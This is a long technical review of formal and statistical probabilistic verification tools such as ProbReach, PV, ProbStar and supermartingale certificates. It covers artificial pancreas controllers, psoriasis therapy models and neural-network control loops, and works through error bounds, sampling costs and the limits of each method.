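The result for the background dose can be checked by hand. When the insulin dose is constant, the insulin variables don't change, and the two glucose equations become linear. Their solution peaks about 129 minutes after the meal, when the blood compartment holds an extra 0.513 mmol of glucose for every mmol that the meal supplies. This compartment has a volume of 16 litres, and glucose can rise by 9.89 mmol/L before it reaches 16. The largest safe meal therefore supplies

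9.89 × 16 / 0.513 ≈ 308 mmol.

The model assumes that the body absorbs 80% of the carbohydrate, and a mmol of glucose weighs 0.18 grams, so the meal contains 308 × 0.18 / 0.8 ≈ 69.4 grams. This is exactly the published figure. (The equations as printed multiply the meal's glucose by an extra 0.18. That must be a misprint, because no meal in the range they searched could then raise glucose to 16.)

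Shmarov's thesis gives 75 grams for the same case. By the same calculation, a 75-gram meal raises glucose to 16.8, which is unsafe in the thesis's own model. The figure may be the far edge of an undecided box, since 75 is five-eighths of the 120-gram search range and repeated halving would put an edge there. This error is more serious than the wrong sixth decimals in ProbReach's other results, because it overstates the safe meal size by enough to matter to a patient.

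The 2017 paper also misapplies its result on the largest meal the controllers can handle. The proven limit of 88 grams holds for a patient who starts from a steady state. By lunchtime the pump has already responded to breakfast, and Shmarov notes in the thesis that the controllers can then handle a larger meal. The paper attributes the remaining failures to lunch exceeding the limit, since lunch averages 90 grams. But lunch is above 88 grams on 58% of days, and the safety-only controller fails on only 21%.

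### Which results are certain

In their slides, Shmarov and Zuliani label their pancreas results "statistical" for the gains and their failure probabilities, and "formal" for the largest meals and the background dose. To choose the dose, they used ProbReach to prove that every rate from 0.05534 to 0.05564 units per minute brings glucose to within about 0.03 mmol/L of the target after 2,000 minutes and keeps it there for another 1,000. They used a rate of 0.0555.

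Even the formal results apply to only one hypothetical patient, who weighs 100 kilograms. In the model, if the background dose is scaled to body weight, the largest meal that is safe on that dose is also proportional to body weight. A 70-kilogram patient with otherwise identical constants could therefore safely eat only 48.6 grams. The 2017 controllers also receive continuous, error-free blood glucose readings, which no real sensor can provide.

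### Digital controllers and noisy sensors

A real controller takes a reading every few minutes and keeps its output constant in between. This can destabilize a controller that would be stable with continuous readings. Suppose a quantity x follows dx/dt = x + u, and the controller sets u = −Kx. With continuous readings, dx/dt = (1 − K)x, so x shrinks towards zero for any K above 1. If the controller reads x only once per time unit, each reading is e − K(e − 1) times the previous one. For K = 3 this factor is about −2.4, so the readings alternate in sign and grow in size. With this sampling, x shrinks towards zero only if K is between 1 and about 2.16.

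In 2017 the authors considered digital controllers impractical to analyse, because every reading adds a jump. Two years later, Shmarov, Bartocci and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, found a way to design them by using the expensive solver sparingly:

1. A fast, ordinary simulator estimates the safety probability for many candidate gains, and the cross-entropy search picks the best.
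2. Before simulating a candidate, the program checks a linear approximation of the system. If that approximation is unstable, as in the example with K = 3, the real system is unstable too, and the program discards the candidate.
3. ProbReach computes a confidence interval for the winner.
4. If this interval and the simulator's overlap too little, the simulator gets a finer time step and the search runs again.
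5. If the lower end of ProbReach's interval is below the required safety probability, the program tries a more complex controller, going from the K_p term alone to two terms and then all three.

The paper proves the theorem behind step 2, but the matrix printed for the test has two blocks swapped and a wrong sign, so anyone programming the test should derive the matrix again. In the three case studies, the test rejected none of the candidates for the pancreas, only one or two for a system of water tanks, and 72 of the 214 candidates with all three terms for an engine's fuel control.

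The pancreas model now has a ninth variable for glucose in the tissue, where the sensor sits. The sensor takes a reading every five minutes, with a random error. Glucose must also be within 0.25 mmol/L of the target for the last half hour of the day. The table gives 99% confidence intervals for the probability of staying safe.

| Controller terms | Pancreas (required: 0.95) | Fuel control (required: 0.96) |
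|---|---|---|
| K_p | 0.938 to 0.988 | 0.783 to 0.834 |
| K_p, K_i | 0.939 to 0.989 | 0.954 to 1 |
| K_p, K_i, K_d | 0.942 to 0.992 | 0.963 to 1 |

No pancreas controller passed. The paper calls the last one very close, but the test was nearly impossible to pass. The intervals are 0.05 wide, so the lower end can reach 0.95 only if the upper end reaches 1. If the true probability is 0.967, the middle of the last interval, an interval 0.02 wide would probably have met the requirement. By the normal approximation, that width would take about 2,100 samples instead of 340. The pancreas intervals also overlap almost completely, so they give no reason to prefer three terms to one.

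The water-tank example has four connected tanks and two controllers. Water disappears and the valves change at random. With K_p and K_i terms, the controllers kept the levels safe with a probability between 0.94 and 0.99. Adding K_d terms to both lowered this to between 0.90 and 0.95. The best controller with all three terms can't be worse, because setting K_d to zero gives the simpler one. The paper acknowledges that the search had more gains to explore and missed the good ones.

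The journal version, *Automated synthesis of safe digital controllers for sampled-data stochastic nonlinear systems* (2020), has the same three case studies.

### Choosing a dose of light

The same approach could help a doctor choose the fewest cycles of psoriasis therapy that make a relapse unlikely. In the psoriasis model, each cycle has 48 hours of ultraviolet light and 8 hours of rest. According to Shmarov, the model without random parameters predicts an early relapse if the patient receives fewer than seven cycles. Shmarov varied the strength of the diseased stem cells but computed relapse probabilities only for five cycles. To choose the number of cycles, a user would repeat the computation for six cycles, seven and so on, with two more jumps each time.

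The numbers also need checking before anyone uses them. Shmarov (2016), in *Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, gives a relapse probability between 0.904 and 0.928 for a stem-cell strength of 0.495. In the thesis, the probability is close to 1 for every strength above 0.45, so either the model changed or one of the results is wrong.

Convenience and safety also matter, alongside a low probability of relapse. *Individualised computational modelling of immune mediated disease onset, flare and clearance* describes a later model, which predicts that five sessions a week clear psoriasis more often than three. The improvement is modest and may not justify the inconvenience and the risk of burns.

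### How large a system can be

| Task | State variables | Random parameters | Parameters to search | Jumps | Method | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest first meal | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | enclosures | about 1 hour |
| Psoriasis relapse | 6 | 1 | 1 | 9 | enclosures | 70 hours |
| PID gains, continuous | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | sampling | 26 to 44 hours |
| PID gains, digital | 9 | about 290 | 3 | about 290 | sampling | 35 hours |

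The number of parameters limits enclosures more than the number of state variables or jumps does. ProbReach could compute enclosures with nine jumps and two parameters, but the four random parameters in the anaesthesia model were too many for a narrow enclosure. Sampling worked for the digital pancreas even though every sensor reading adds a random error and a jump. So for a controller with several gains and realistic noise, ProbReach can give a confidence interval but not an enclosure.

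All of these designs also need an accurate model of the system, and newer work tries to do without one. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) learns a finite approximation of an unknown system from samples of its behaviour, then designs a controller for the approximation. This guarantee is also statistical, since it holds with a stated confidence over the samples. For the artificial pancreas, *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) proposes a controller that needs no model of the individual patient and little enough computation to run on a wearable device. This addresses the main weakness of the 2017 study, whose guarantees hold only for a patient whose constants exactly match those in the model.

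## What a guaranteed interval would say about a loop with a learned component

A neural network controller may have thousands of trained weights, and nobody can tell how it will behave by reading them, whereas an engineer can explain what each of a PID controller's three gains does. A guaranteed limit on the network's probability of failure would therefore be especially useful, but nobody seems to have published a use of ProbReach on a learned component. The closest case is the digital pancreas of Shmarov and colleagues, which has an ordinary PID controller. Other methods do give probability guarantees for neural controllers, for example in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*. We have to argue from the definitions to find out what ProbReach's interval would mean for a loop with a learned component and how much computation it would take.

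### A network as a reset

The definitions permit a neural network because Shmarov allows a reset to be any computable function. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function such as tanh. Since tanh(x) = 1 − 2/(e^(2x) + 1), a solver that can handle exponentials can also handle tanh.

When a network chooses from a list, such as "brake" or "don't brake", its choice is discontinuous and so can't be written as a computable function. The modeller has to write it as two jumps instead. One is possible when the score for braking is at least as high as the score for not braking, and the other when it is at most as high. If the scores are equal, both jumps are possible.

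For digital controllers, Shmarov and colleagues define the controller's output as a function of past readings and outputs, and the output stays constant until the next reading. They use a PID formula for this function, but a neural network would also fit the definition. In the hybrid system, a clock variable triggers a jump at every reading, and the reset computes the new output.

A network with one neuron is enough to show how this works. Suppose a quantity x follows dx/dt = x + u, and every 0.5 time units the network sets u = −2·tanh(2x). Solving the equation between two updates gives

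next x = 1.6487x − 1.2974·tanh(2x).

The output never exceeds 2 in magnitude, so the network loses control if x gets much beyond 2. Suppose a state is unsafe if |x| ≥ 3 and a run lasts 5 time units, or ten control periods. Applying the formula repeatedly shows that a run fails if it starts at least 2.0055 from zero. If the starting value of x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.38, the probability of failure is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷.

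### What the interval [0, 5 × 10⁻⁷] would mean

Suppose ProbReach returned the interval [0, 5 × 10⁻⁷] for this loop. This result would prove that, under the assumed distribution, the starting values that lead to failure have a total probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷. The bound would have no confidence level attached, and it would hold regardless of the network's training method or data.

The proof would cover one fixed set of weights, so retraining the network would require a new computation. It would also apply to the network's mathematical formula, not to the code that runs it on a chip. For example, a device that stores the output in 8 bits can produce only 256 values between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart. The modeller would have to include this rounding as an extra error.

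The limit applies to one run of 5 time units. If a run lasts a minute and each minute starts afresh from the assumed distribution, the limit for an hour is 60 times higher, or 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the loop runs continuously, each minute starts where the previous one ended, and the assumed distribution may no longer apply.

The user also has to check every reachability depth. The first update sets the initial output and the other nine are jumps, so a run can fail at any depth from 0 to 9. A query for exactly nine jumps could miss a crash after the third jump.

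An interval with a lower limit of 0 is easier to obtain than most of ProbReach's intervals. The tool only has to prove that every start within 1.91 of zero is safe, because all other starts have a combined probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷. This upper limit requires only "unsat" answers to the query about whether some value reaches the goal, and not the harder query about whether some value fails to reach it.

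The errors in ProbReach's published results are still a concern at this scale. For the ball with two bounces, the upper limit was about 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ too low, which is eleven times the width of this interval. An error of that kind would probably have less effect here, because few runs start near the edge of the goal set. Moving the edge by 0.001 would change the failure probability by only about 1.4%. But nobody can be sure the errors would stay this small until someone finds their cause.

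### Three million test runs

The usual alternative is to run the loop many times and count the failures. If the probability of failure is p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻⁶, this falls to 5% after about 3 million runs, so 3 million runs without a failure support the claim that p is below 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. If one run fails, the same claim requires about 4.7 million runs in total.

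Such a test often rejects a good system. A loop that fails with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷ comfortably satisfies the claim but has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million runs without a failure.

If the test runs are simulations of the same model, a correct enclosure is better evidence, because it depends on the same assumptions and has no sampling error. An enclosure can't replace physical tests, because they include worn valves, odd drivers and anything else the modeller left out. But physical tests apply only to the version tested, so after retraining the count of failure-free runs goes back to zero, while a new enclosure takes only more computing time.

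### When the assumed distribution is wrong

The total variation distance between two distributions, written η, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Failure is one event, so if the true distribution is η away from the assumed one, the true failure probability can be as high as 5 × 10⁻⁷ + η. The claim "below 10⁻⁶" is therefore guaranteed only if η is below 5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the tool had proved that the modelled probability was exactly 0, η would have to be below 10⁻⁶.

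Few distributions are known that precisely. If the standard deviation of the starting value is really 0.42 instead of 0.38, the distance η is about 0.048 and the failure probability rises fourteenfold to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, so the claim no longer holds.

The failure probability changed by much less than 0.048 because the two distributions differ mainly near the middle, where every run is safe. Total variation bounds only the worst-case change. If the true density is never more than c times the assumed density, the failure probability is at most c times the computed upper bound, so c = 2 would be enough here. But this condition is hard to meet in the tails, where failures happen. The ratio of the two densities is already 11 at the edge of the goal set and grows beyond it.

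ProbReach can allow for some of this uncertainty. The modeller can write the starting value as s times a standard normal variable and make s a nondeterministic parameter between 0.36 and 0.42. The tool then bounds the failure probability for every s in that range. This accounts for error in the standard deviation, but still assumes that the distribution is normal.

A few hundred observations would reveal a standard deviation that is 10% too small. A rare event missing from the model is much harder to detect. Suppose a loose cable makes the system start at 2.5 once in a million runs. This adds almost 10⁻⁶ to the failure probability. An engineer would need to observe about 3 million starts, as many as there were test runs, without seeing such an event to rule it out with 95% confidence.

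The engineer therefore still needs millions of observations, but with the enclosure they can be observations of the starting conditions instead of tests of the whole loop. This can save a lot of work, because records of starting conditions may already exist, and they remain valid after retraining unless the new network changes those conditions. A ProbReach enclosure covers only the distributions that the user has put into the model. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) addresses changes in the distribution.

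### Noise at every update

The example has one random quantity, fixed at the start. In most real loops, new disturbances also arise during the run. Shmarov and Zuliani define parameters as constant throughout a run, so each new gust of wind or sensor error needs its own parameter.

A loop with ten updates and two sources of noise has 20 such parameters. Halving a box along all 20 sides produces 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 boxes. If the solver can't decide any of these, the next round has about 1.1 trillion. At a millisecond per box, the first round would take 17 minutes and the second 35 years.

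The boxes also have to cover very unlikely values. To keep the total probability of the discarded tails at 10⁻⁷, the tool would have to cut each of 20 normal distributions at about 5.85 standard deviations. The first box would then contain runs in which every gust and every sensor error is that extreme, and some of those runs would probably fail.

In Shmarov's anaesthesia model, four random changes were already too many to get a narrow enclosure, and the digital pancreas has about 288 sensor errors a day. Shmarov and colleagues describe the search for a controller in such systems as "currently infeasible for fully formal approaches" and use sampling instead.

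### Many updates and loose bounds

Even without noise, every update lengthens the formula by adding a jump, a time variable, and new copies of the state variables and the network. A network with two layers of 64 neurons adds 128 tanh terms per update. At 50 updates a second, a ten-second run has 500 updates, so its formula would contain 64,000 tanh terms. Because the update times are known in advance, a modeller could replace most of the time variables with constants, but the copies of the network would remain. The enclosures in Shmarov's thesis cover at most nine jumps.

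Interval arithmetic also gives loose bounds when a network's output feeds back into its input. In the one-neuron example, suppose x starts between −0.1 and 0.1. The table compares the true range of x after each control period with the range from plain interval arithmetic.

| Control periods | True range of x | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100 to 0.100 | −0.100 to 0.100 |
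| 1 | −0.091 to 0.091 | −0.421 to 0.421 |
| 2 | −0.084 to 0.084 | −1.585 to 1.585 |
| 3 | −0.077 to 0.077 | −3.906 to 3.906 |

The network steadily brings x towards zero, but after three periods the computed range includes unsafe states because interval arithmetic treats x and u as unrelated. It allows for a large positive x together with a large positive u, although the network always pushes x back towards zero. Near zero, each update multiplies the width of the computed range by about 4.2, or by 1.9 million over ten updates.

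Smaller boxes solve the problem, and solvers such as dReal split boxes internally for this reason, but splitting takes most of the computation. Everett, Habibi and How (2021) describe a similar trade-off in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, for methods that bound the states a neural loop can reach. The fast methods they discuss give bounds too loose to verify anything useful, and the tighter ones are too slow to run while the system is operating. They developed a faster method with looser bounds and used some of the time saved to split the set of inputs, which more than made up for the looseness.

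### Loops that use a camera

The network in the example reads x directly. A network that reads camera images is much harder to include, because the model needs an equation that gives the image as a function of a few state variables. No one can write that equation, because the image depends on the light, the weather, the dirt on the lens and the shape of everything in view.

The modeller can only replace the camera and its network with an assumed error, for example by giving the controller the true distance to the car ahead plus a random number. Shmarov and colleagues do this for the glucose sensor, whose error they assume to be normal with a standard deviation of 0.25 mmol/L and independent from one reading to the next. Because the model would leave out the perception network, the enclosure would apply only to the controller and the assumed error.

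It is dangerous to assume that a network's errors on camera images are independent. Suppose that a network misses the car ahead in 1% of images, and that a crash happens if it misses the car ten times in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash over ten images is 10⁻²⁰. If the car's unusual colour causes the misses, the network may miss it in all ten images, and the probability could be close to 1%. ProbReach would compute a correct interval under either assumption.

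A test on 10,000 independent images can't establish a rate of serious mistakes as low as one in a million either. If the network makes none, the rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, and that bound is 300 times too high.

A safer model gives the error a range but no distribution. Suppose the tool proves that the failure probability is at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ for all errors up to some size, and tests show that larger errors occur in at most a fraction β of runs. The overall failure probability is then at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ + β. The tool must not split the error ranges, because the bound must also hold when the error depends on the random parameters, as when a camera does worse in the rain. The tests still limit the overall claim, since showing that β is below 10⁻⁶ takes about 3 million runs without a large error.

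### Loops for which the method is plausible

These difficulties are less serious when only a few random quantities matter. If only 2 of 20 parameters had much effect, the sensitivity analysis that Shmarov suggests could limit the splitting to those two, producing 4 boxes instead of more than a million. ProbReach doesn't do this yet, and the solver would still have to prove each box safe for the full range of the other 18 parameters.

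A weaker claim also takes less work to prove, because the user can stop the run sooner. To prove that the one-neuron loop fails with probability below 1%, the tool only has to check starts within 0.98 of zero. These are far from the edge of the goal set, which is at 2.0055, so fairly loose bounds may be enough. The claim is also less sensitive to errors in the distribution, since an η of 0.001 would hardly affect it.

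When there are too many parameters for enclosures, the user can sample instead, but each sample takes a long time in a loop with many updates. For the pancreas controller with all three PID terms, the verification step took 788 minutes of processor time for roughly 340 samples, or a little over two minutes each. At that speed, the 300 failure-free samples that support "below 1%" with 95% confidence would take about 12 hours. The 3 million samples for "below 10⁻⁶" would take 13 years of processor time, or about five months on the 32-core machine that Shmarov and colleagues used. A neural controller would probably be slower, because the solver would have to evaluate the network at each update.

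Enclosures are therefore plausible for a loop that has one or two random quantities fixed at the start and a small, smooth network that takes a few numbers as input and makes at most about ten decisions per run. Some medical dosing loops are like this. In the psoriasis model, for example, a small network could set the strength of the ultraviolet light at the start of each of the five cycles. ProbReach has already computed enclosures for that model, and the network would add only five evaluations to the formula.

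The problem would be easier still if the network acted only once. For example, a network could set the gains of an artificial pancreas from the patient's body weight, and an ordinary PID controller would then run without the network. The network would appear only in the starting values, and the number of jumps would stay the same. With weight as the only random parameter and a single meal, the problem would be similar in size to the hour-long search for the largest safe meal.

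A car that steers by camera is at the other extreme. At 30 images a second, it makes 300 updates in ten seconds, each with its own perception error, and the distribution of those errors is unknown. An enclosure is infeasible for such a loop, and a confidence interval would be only as reliable as the assumed error model.

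## Probability guarantees obtained so far for neural networks and the loops they control

Several tools compute guaranteed probabilities for neural networks, and some split boxes much as ProbReach does. Most bound the probability that a network gives a bad output when its inputs are random. A network that controls something is harder to analyse, because each output affects the next input. The tools for such loops work only with simple physics, give only an upper or only a lower bound on the probability, or give a result that holds only at a stated confidence level.

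### Splitting the inputs of a network

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, present a tool called PV. The user supplies a network, a distribution for its input x, and a function g that is at least 0 when the network's output for x is acceptable. PV bounds the probability p that g(x) ≥ 0 by splitting boxes and adding up their probabilities, as ProbReach does, so at every moment

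P(boxes proved acceptable) ≤ p ≤ 1 − P(boxes proved unacceptable).

To decide whether a box is acceptable, ProbReach sends two queries to a solver. PV instead computes a range that is certain to contain every value of g in the box, which it can do because a network is an explicit formula. If the whole range is at least 0, the box is acceptable, and if the whole range is below 0, it is unacceptable. Otherwise PV cuts the box in two. It works first on the undecided boxes with the highest probabilities, processing many in parallel.

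PV computes the range with a method called CROWN, which encloses each curved function in the network between two straight lines. The one-neuron controller shows why this helps. For x between −0.1 and 0.1, interval arithmetic gave a range of −0.421 to 0.421 after one control period. Straight lines preserve the link between x and the network's output. For these values of x, tanh(2x) stays within about 0.001 of 1.974x, so the next x stays within about 0.0013 of −0.912x. The new range is −0.0925 to 0.0925, barely wider than the true range of −0.0912 to 0.0912. (Boetius and colleagues apply PV only to networks on their own, not to loops.)

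PV also cuts boxes more selectively than ProbReach, which halves every side. PV halves one side at a time, so each cut produces only two pieces, however many inputs the network has. To choose the side, it tries each possible cut with quick interval arithmetic. Suppose that g = 4x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 1 and that both inputs lie between 0 and 1. PV halves the range of x₁ because g is at least 1 throughout the upper half, whereas halving the range of x₂ would leave the sign of g undetermined in both halves.

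PV handles an input with an unlimited range without cutting it off. It splits the range at 1, then at 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the last piece soon has a negligible probability.

Boetius and colleagues prove that both bounds converge to p if g is exactly 0 with probability zero. Adding the same condition corrects Shmarov's theorem for ProbReach. Neural networks usually meet this condition because they contain no equality constraint like the cannonball's "height = 0".

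One test of PV used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that steer crewless aircraft away from collisions. Each network has 5 inputs and 300 neurons. For three of the networks, the table gives the share of inputs on which the network breaks a safety rule, when inputs are uniformly distributed over a certain range. The exact shares come from another tool, which ran on faster hardware.

| Network | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 hour | Exact share | Time for exact share |
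|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

Sampling gives an interval of the same width much sooner. For the first network, about 9,400 random inputs are enough for a 99% confidence interval 0.63 percentage points wide, and an ordinary computer can run a network this small on all of them in under a second. The hour of computing is worthwhile only if the interval must be certain to contain the true probability.

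PV's results also suggest that ProbReach's logic solver is a slow way to analyse a network. FairSquare, an older tool from 2017, also refines its boxes with a logic solver. Boetius and colleagues compared it with PV on networks with one or two neurons and two or three inputs. On the problems both tools solved, the median time was 44 seconds for FairSquare and 4 seconds for PV.

The number of inputs limits PV more than the number of neurons does. In one test, PV checked whether networks that predict income from census data treat men and women alike. It handled seven inputs in under half an hour but could not finish eight within an hour. With four inputs, networks of up to 10,000 neurons took hardly any longer than small ones. Network size may matter more on other problems, because the larger networks here predicted income no better and may have learned equally simple rules.

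Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use sampling to choose where to split the input space. They run random inputs through the network and keep mostly those whose outputs are close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. They then fit a regression tree, which divides the inputs into boxes with similar outputs. CROWN then checks each box, so an unlucky sample can waste time but can't make the limits wrong.

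For normally distributed inputs, this method produced intervals between 0.015 and 0.076 wide for nine ACAS Xu networks, taking 47 to 386 seconds for each. The four intervals for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and 100 neurons were wider, between 0.08 and 0.65, and they apply to single outputs, not whole landings.

Li and colleagues also compared their method with a basic branch-and-bound method, which ran out of time on all nine ACAS Xu networks. This doesn't show that their method is faster than PV, because the basic method always halved a box's longest side, whereas PV normally chooses its cuts more carefully.

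### Splitting on neurons

An image has far too many inputs for any of these methods. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the network's neurons instead. A ReLU neuron passes on a positive signal unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Fixing the sign of the signal at every neuron makes the network a linear function, and the inputs that produce those signs form a region with flat sides. The program splits one neuron at a time and uses linear bounds for the neurons it hasn't split yet.

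Wang and Tsiotras checked whether a network still classified images correctly with probability at least 0.95 after random noise was added. For small colour photographs with 3,072 inputs and a network with ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, their neuron-splitting method settled every test case, in 7 seconds on average, while PV settled 43%. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, PV settled 92% and neuron splitting only 48%. But PV doesn't always do better with few inputs. On a set of control networks with two to five inputs, neuron splitting settled every case and PV settled 92%.

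In practice the guarantee is statistical, because Wang and Tsiotras estimate the probability of each flat-sided region from random samples. Their confidence is above 99.99% in nearly all cases. Sampling the network directly gives the same kind of guarantee with less computation. If a network correctly classifies all 180 noisy copies of an image, its probability of a correct answer is at least 0.95 with 99.99% confidence. Neuron splitting would have a clear advantage over sampling only if the program computed the regions' probabilities rigorously.

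### Probabilistic star sets

Hoang-Dung Tran and his colleagues describe random inputs with probabilistic star sets, or ProbStars. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines such a set by a centre c, a matrix V and a list of linear conditions. It contains the points

x = c + Vα, for all α with Cα ≤ d,

where α is a vector of normally distributed numbers. The probability of the set is the probability that Cα ≤ d.

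A linear layer of a network changes only c and V. A ReLU neuron splits the set in two by the sign of its input and adds a condition to each part. After the last layer, the output in each part is a linear function of α, so the unsafe outputs correspond to a few more linear conditions. The program then adds up the probabilities of the unsafe parts.

Tran, Choi and colleagues applied this method to ACAS Xu in *StarV*. For one network, it produced 376,352 parts, of which 80,621 were unsafe. The tool took 21 minutes on 16 cores to calculate a 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ probability of breaking the safety rule. A faster version, which drops parts with a probability below 10⁻⁵, took under four minutes but could only show that the probability was at most 0.054.

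The figure of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ leaves out the tails of the input distribution, which hold 1.3% of the probability. That share matches cutting off each of the five inputs at three standard deviations. For the full distribution, the tool proves only that the probability of breaking the rule is between 9 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.0134.

The figure also disagrees with Tran and colleagues' own check, which found 4 violations in 10 million random samples. At a probability of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, about 90 would be expected. The samples may have come from a different distribution, or the difference may be due to numerical error, since the tool computes the probability of each part numerically. An average error of about 10⁻¹⁰ per part would account for the whole difference.

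Li and colleagues compared their boxes with ProbStars on nine ACAS Xu networks. Their method gave the tighter lower bound on the probability of safe behaviour for all nine, and ProbStars gave the tighter upper bound for eight. An engineer needs the lower bound to prove that a network is safe. Li and colleagues' method also works for tanh networks, for which ProbStars can't give probabilities.

ProbStars can also be used to analyse a closed loop if the network is piecewise linear, the physics is linear and only the starting values are random. StarV analysed a cruise control system over 50 control steps in 29 seconds and gave a probability of 0.9512 that it meets its requirement. The result is probably below 1 only because StarV discards the tails of the starting distributions, since it was the same for 10, 20 and 30 steps and equals the probability that four normal variables all lie within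 2.5 standard deviations of their means. A competing tool that works without probabilities also found that every run it considered met the requirement. If the discarded tails do account for the whole shortfall, StarV has proved that no starting value within the remaining range leads to a failure, and the true probability is between 0.9512 and 1.

### Turning the loop into a Markov model

When new noise arrives at every step, one approach is to replace the loop with a finite model. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early example from 2020, groups the states into boxes. Its program starts from the initial states and uses interval arithmetic to find the boxes that the loop can reach next. It repeats this until it has covered k steps or reached a failure.

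The result is a Markov decision process, a model that combines random moves with free choices. Here the free choice stands for the unknown position within a box. Let F_k(B) be the model's highest probability of failure within k steps from box B. It is 1 if B contains a failure state. Otherwise F₀(B) = 0, and

F_k(B) = max Σ P(B′)·F_{k−1}(B′),

where the sum runs over the boxes B′ that can come next and the maximum covers every choice that some state in B allows. The maximum makes F_k(B) an upper limit on the real loop's probability of failure.

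This limit can be loose. Suppose a network brakes in 99% of the states in a box, and each step carries a crash probability of 0.001 with braking and 0.05 without. The model must use the worst-case probability of 0.05 at every step. If the system stays in the box for ten steps, the limit is 0.40, although a car that always brakes would crash with probability 0.01. Splitting the box where the network stops braking fixes this, but every extra state variable multiplies the number of boxes.

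Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to networks that choose their actions at random. The probability of each action varies within a box, so their model gives it a range, such as 0.7 to 0.8. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2023) describes a similar method for aircraft collision avoidance. It allows for every action the network might choose in each cell and bounds the collision probability for the worst combination.

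### Supermartingale certificates

A certificate can bound the probability of failure without following the noise from step to step. Mathias Lechner, Đorđe Žikelić, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger developed this approach for learned controllers in 2022 and 2023. It can be worked through by hand for the one-neuron loop. Suppose the loop now receives a random push w at every update:

next x = f(x) + w, where f(x) = 1.6487x − 1.2974·tanh(2x)

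and w is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The loop starts with |x| at most 0.5. It should bring |x| down to 0.3 without ever reaching an unsafe state, where |x| ≥ 3. There is no limit on how many pushes a run may take.

A certificate consists of a function V, which is never negative, and a number λ. They must meet two conditions:

- V is at least λ in every unsafe state.
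- In every state outside the target where V is below λ, the expected value of V after the next update is lower than its present value by at least some fixed amount ε > 0.

A quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value is called a supermartingale. Now stop each run when it reaches the target or when V reaches λ, whichever comes first. The steady decrease ensures that one of these happens eventually. Since V falls on average, its expected value at the stopping time is at most its starting value V(x₀). But if V reaches λ with probability q, its expected value at that time is also at least qλ. Therefore

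q ≤ V(x₀)/λ.

A run can't become unsafe before V reaches λ, so this also limits the probability of becoming unsafe before reaching the target.

For the one-neuron loop, V(x) = x² and λ = 3.24 work. V reaches λ when |x| = 1.8, well before the unsafe states. The expected value of V after an update is f(x)² + 0.01. At x = 1.8 this is 2.81, down from 3.24 before the update. For every |x| between 0.3 and 1.8, the expected decrease is at least 0.039. V is at most 0.25 at the start, so the probability that the loop becomes unsafe before reaching the target is at most 0.25/3.24, or about 0.077.

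The function V(x) = x⁴ also meets the conditions and lowers the upper limit to 0.006. The true probability must be far smaller, because the controller brings x to within 0.21 of zero in one update from any permitted start, and the pushes are typically about 0.1. The certificate gives no lower limit, so it can't show how loose the upper limit is.

The great advantage is that the conditions involve only the current state, so checking them for this loop means checking a single variable, however many updates a run takes. Without a target, the upper bound on the probability of failure over unlimited time would have to be 1, because normally distributed noise is sure to push x out of the safe range eventually. A useful claim about unlimited time needs noise that is bounded or fades as the system settles.

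For most systems, V is too hard to guess. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) describes how to train a second neural network to serve as V. A logic solver then looks for a state that breaks the conditions. If it finds one, the program adds it to the training data and tries again. As with ProbReach's queries, an "unsat" answer provides the proof. On every benchmark, the resulting limits were about the same as those from older methods or lower.

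*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to noise that acts continuously and to systems that must stay in the target after reaching it. One example is an inverted pendulum that a neural network keeps upright.

Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, combine fresh noise with unknown constants. They turn each unknown constant into an extra state variable that never changes, much as ProbReach does with its parameters. In their running example, a controller tries to move a number s from between 2 and 3 up to 90. As long as s is between 0 and 100, each step is

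next s = s + a + u₁ + u₂w,

where the controller chooses a between 0 and 0.6 and w is uniformly distributed between −0.75 and 0.25. The constants u₁ and u₂ are unknown, but both lie between −1 and 1.

Their algorithm looks for the values of u₁ and u₂ for which some controller reaches 90 with probability at least 0.9, and for the values for which every controller fails with probability at least 0.1. The user can limit the area left undecided. The result is like ProbReach's map of a goal set and can have an equally sharp border. For instance, if u₂ = 0, the walk isn't random, so a suitable controller is certain to reach 90 when u₁ is above −0.6, and no controller can reach it otherwise.

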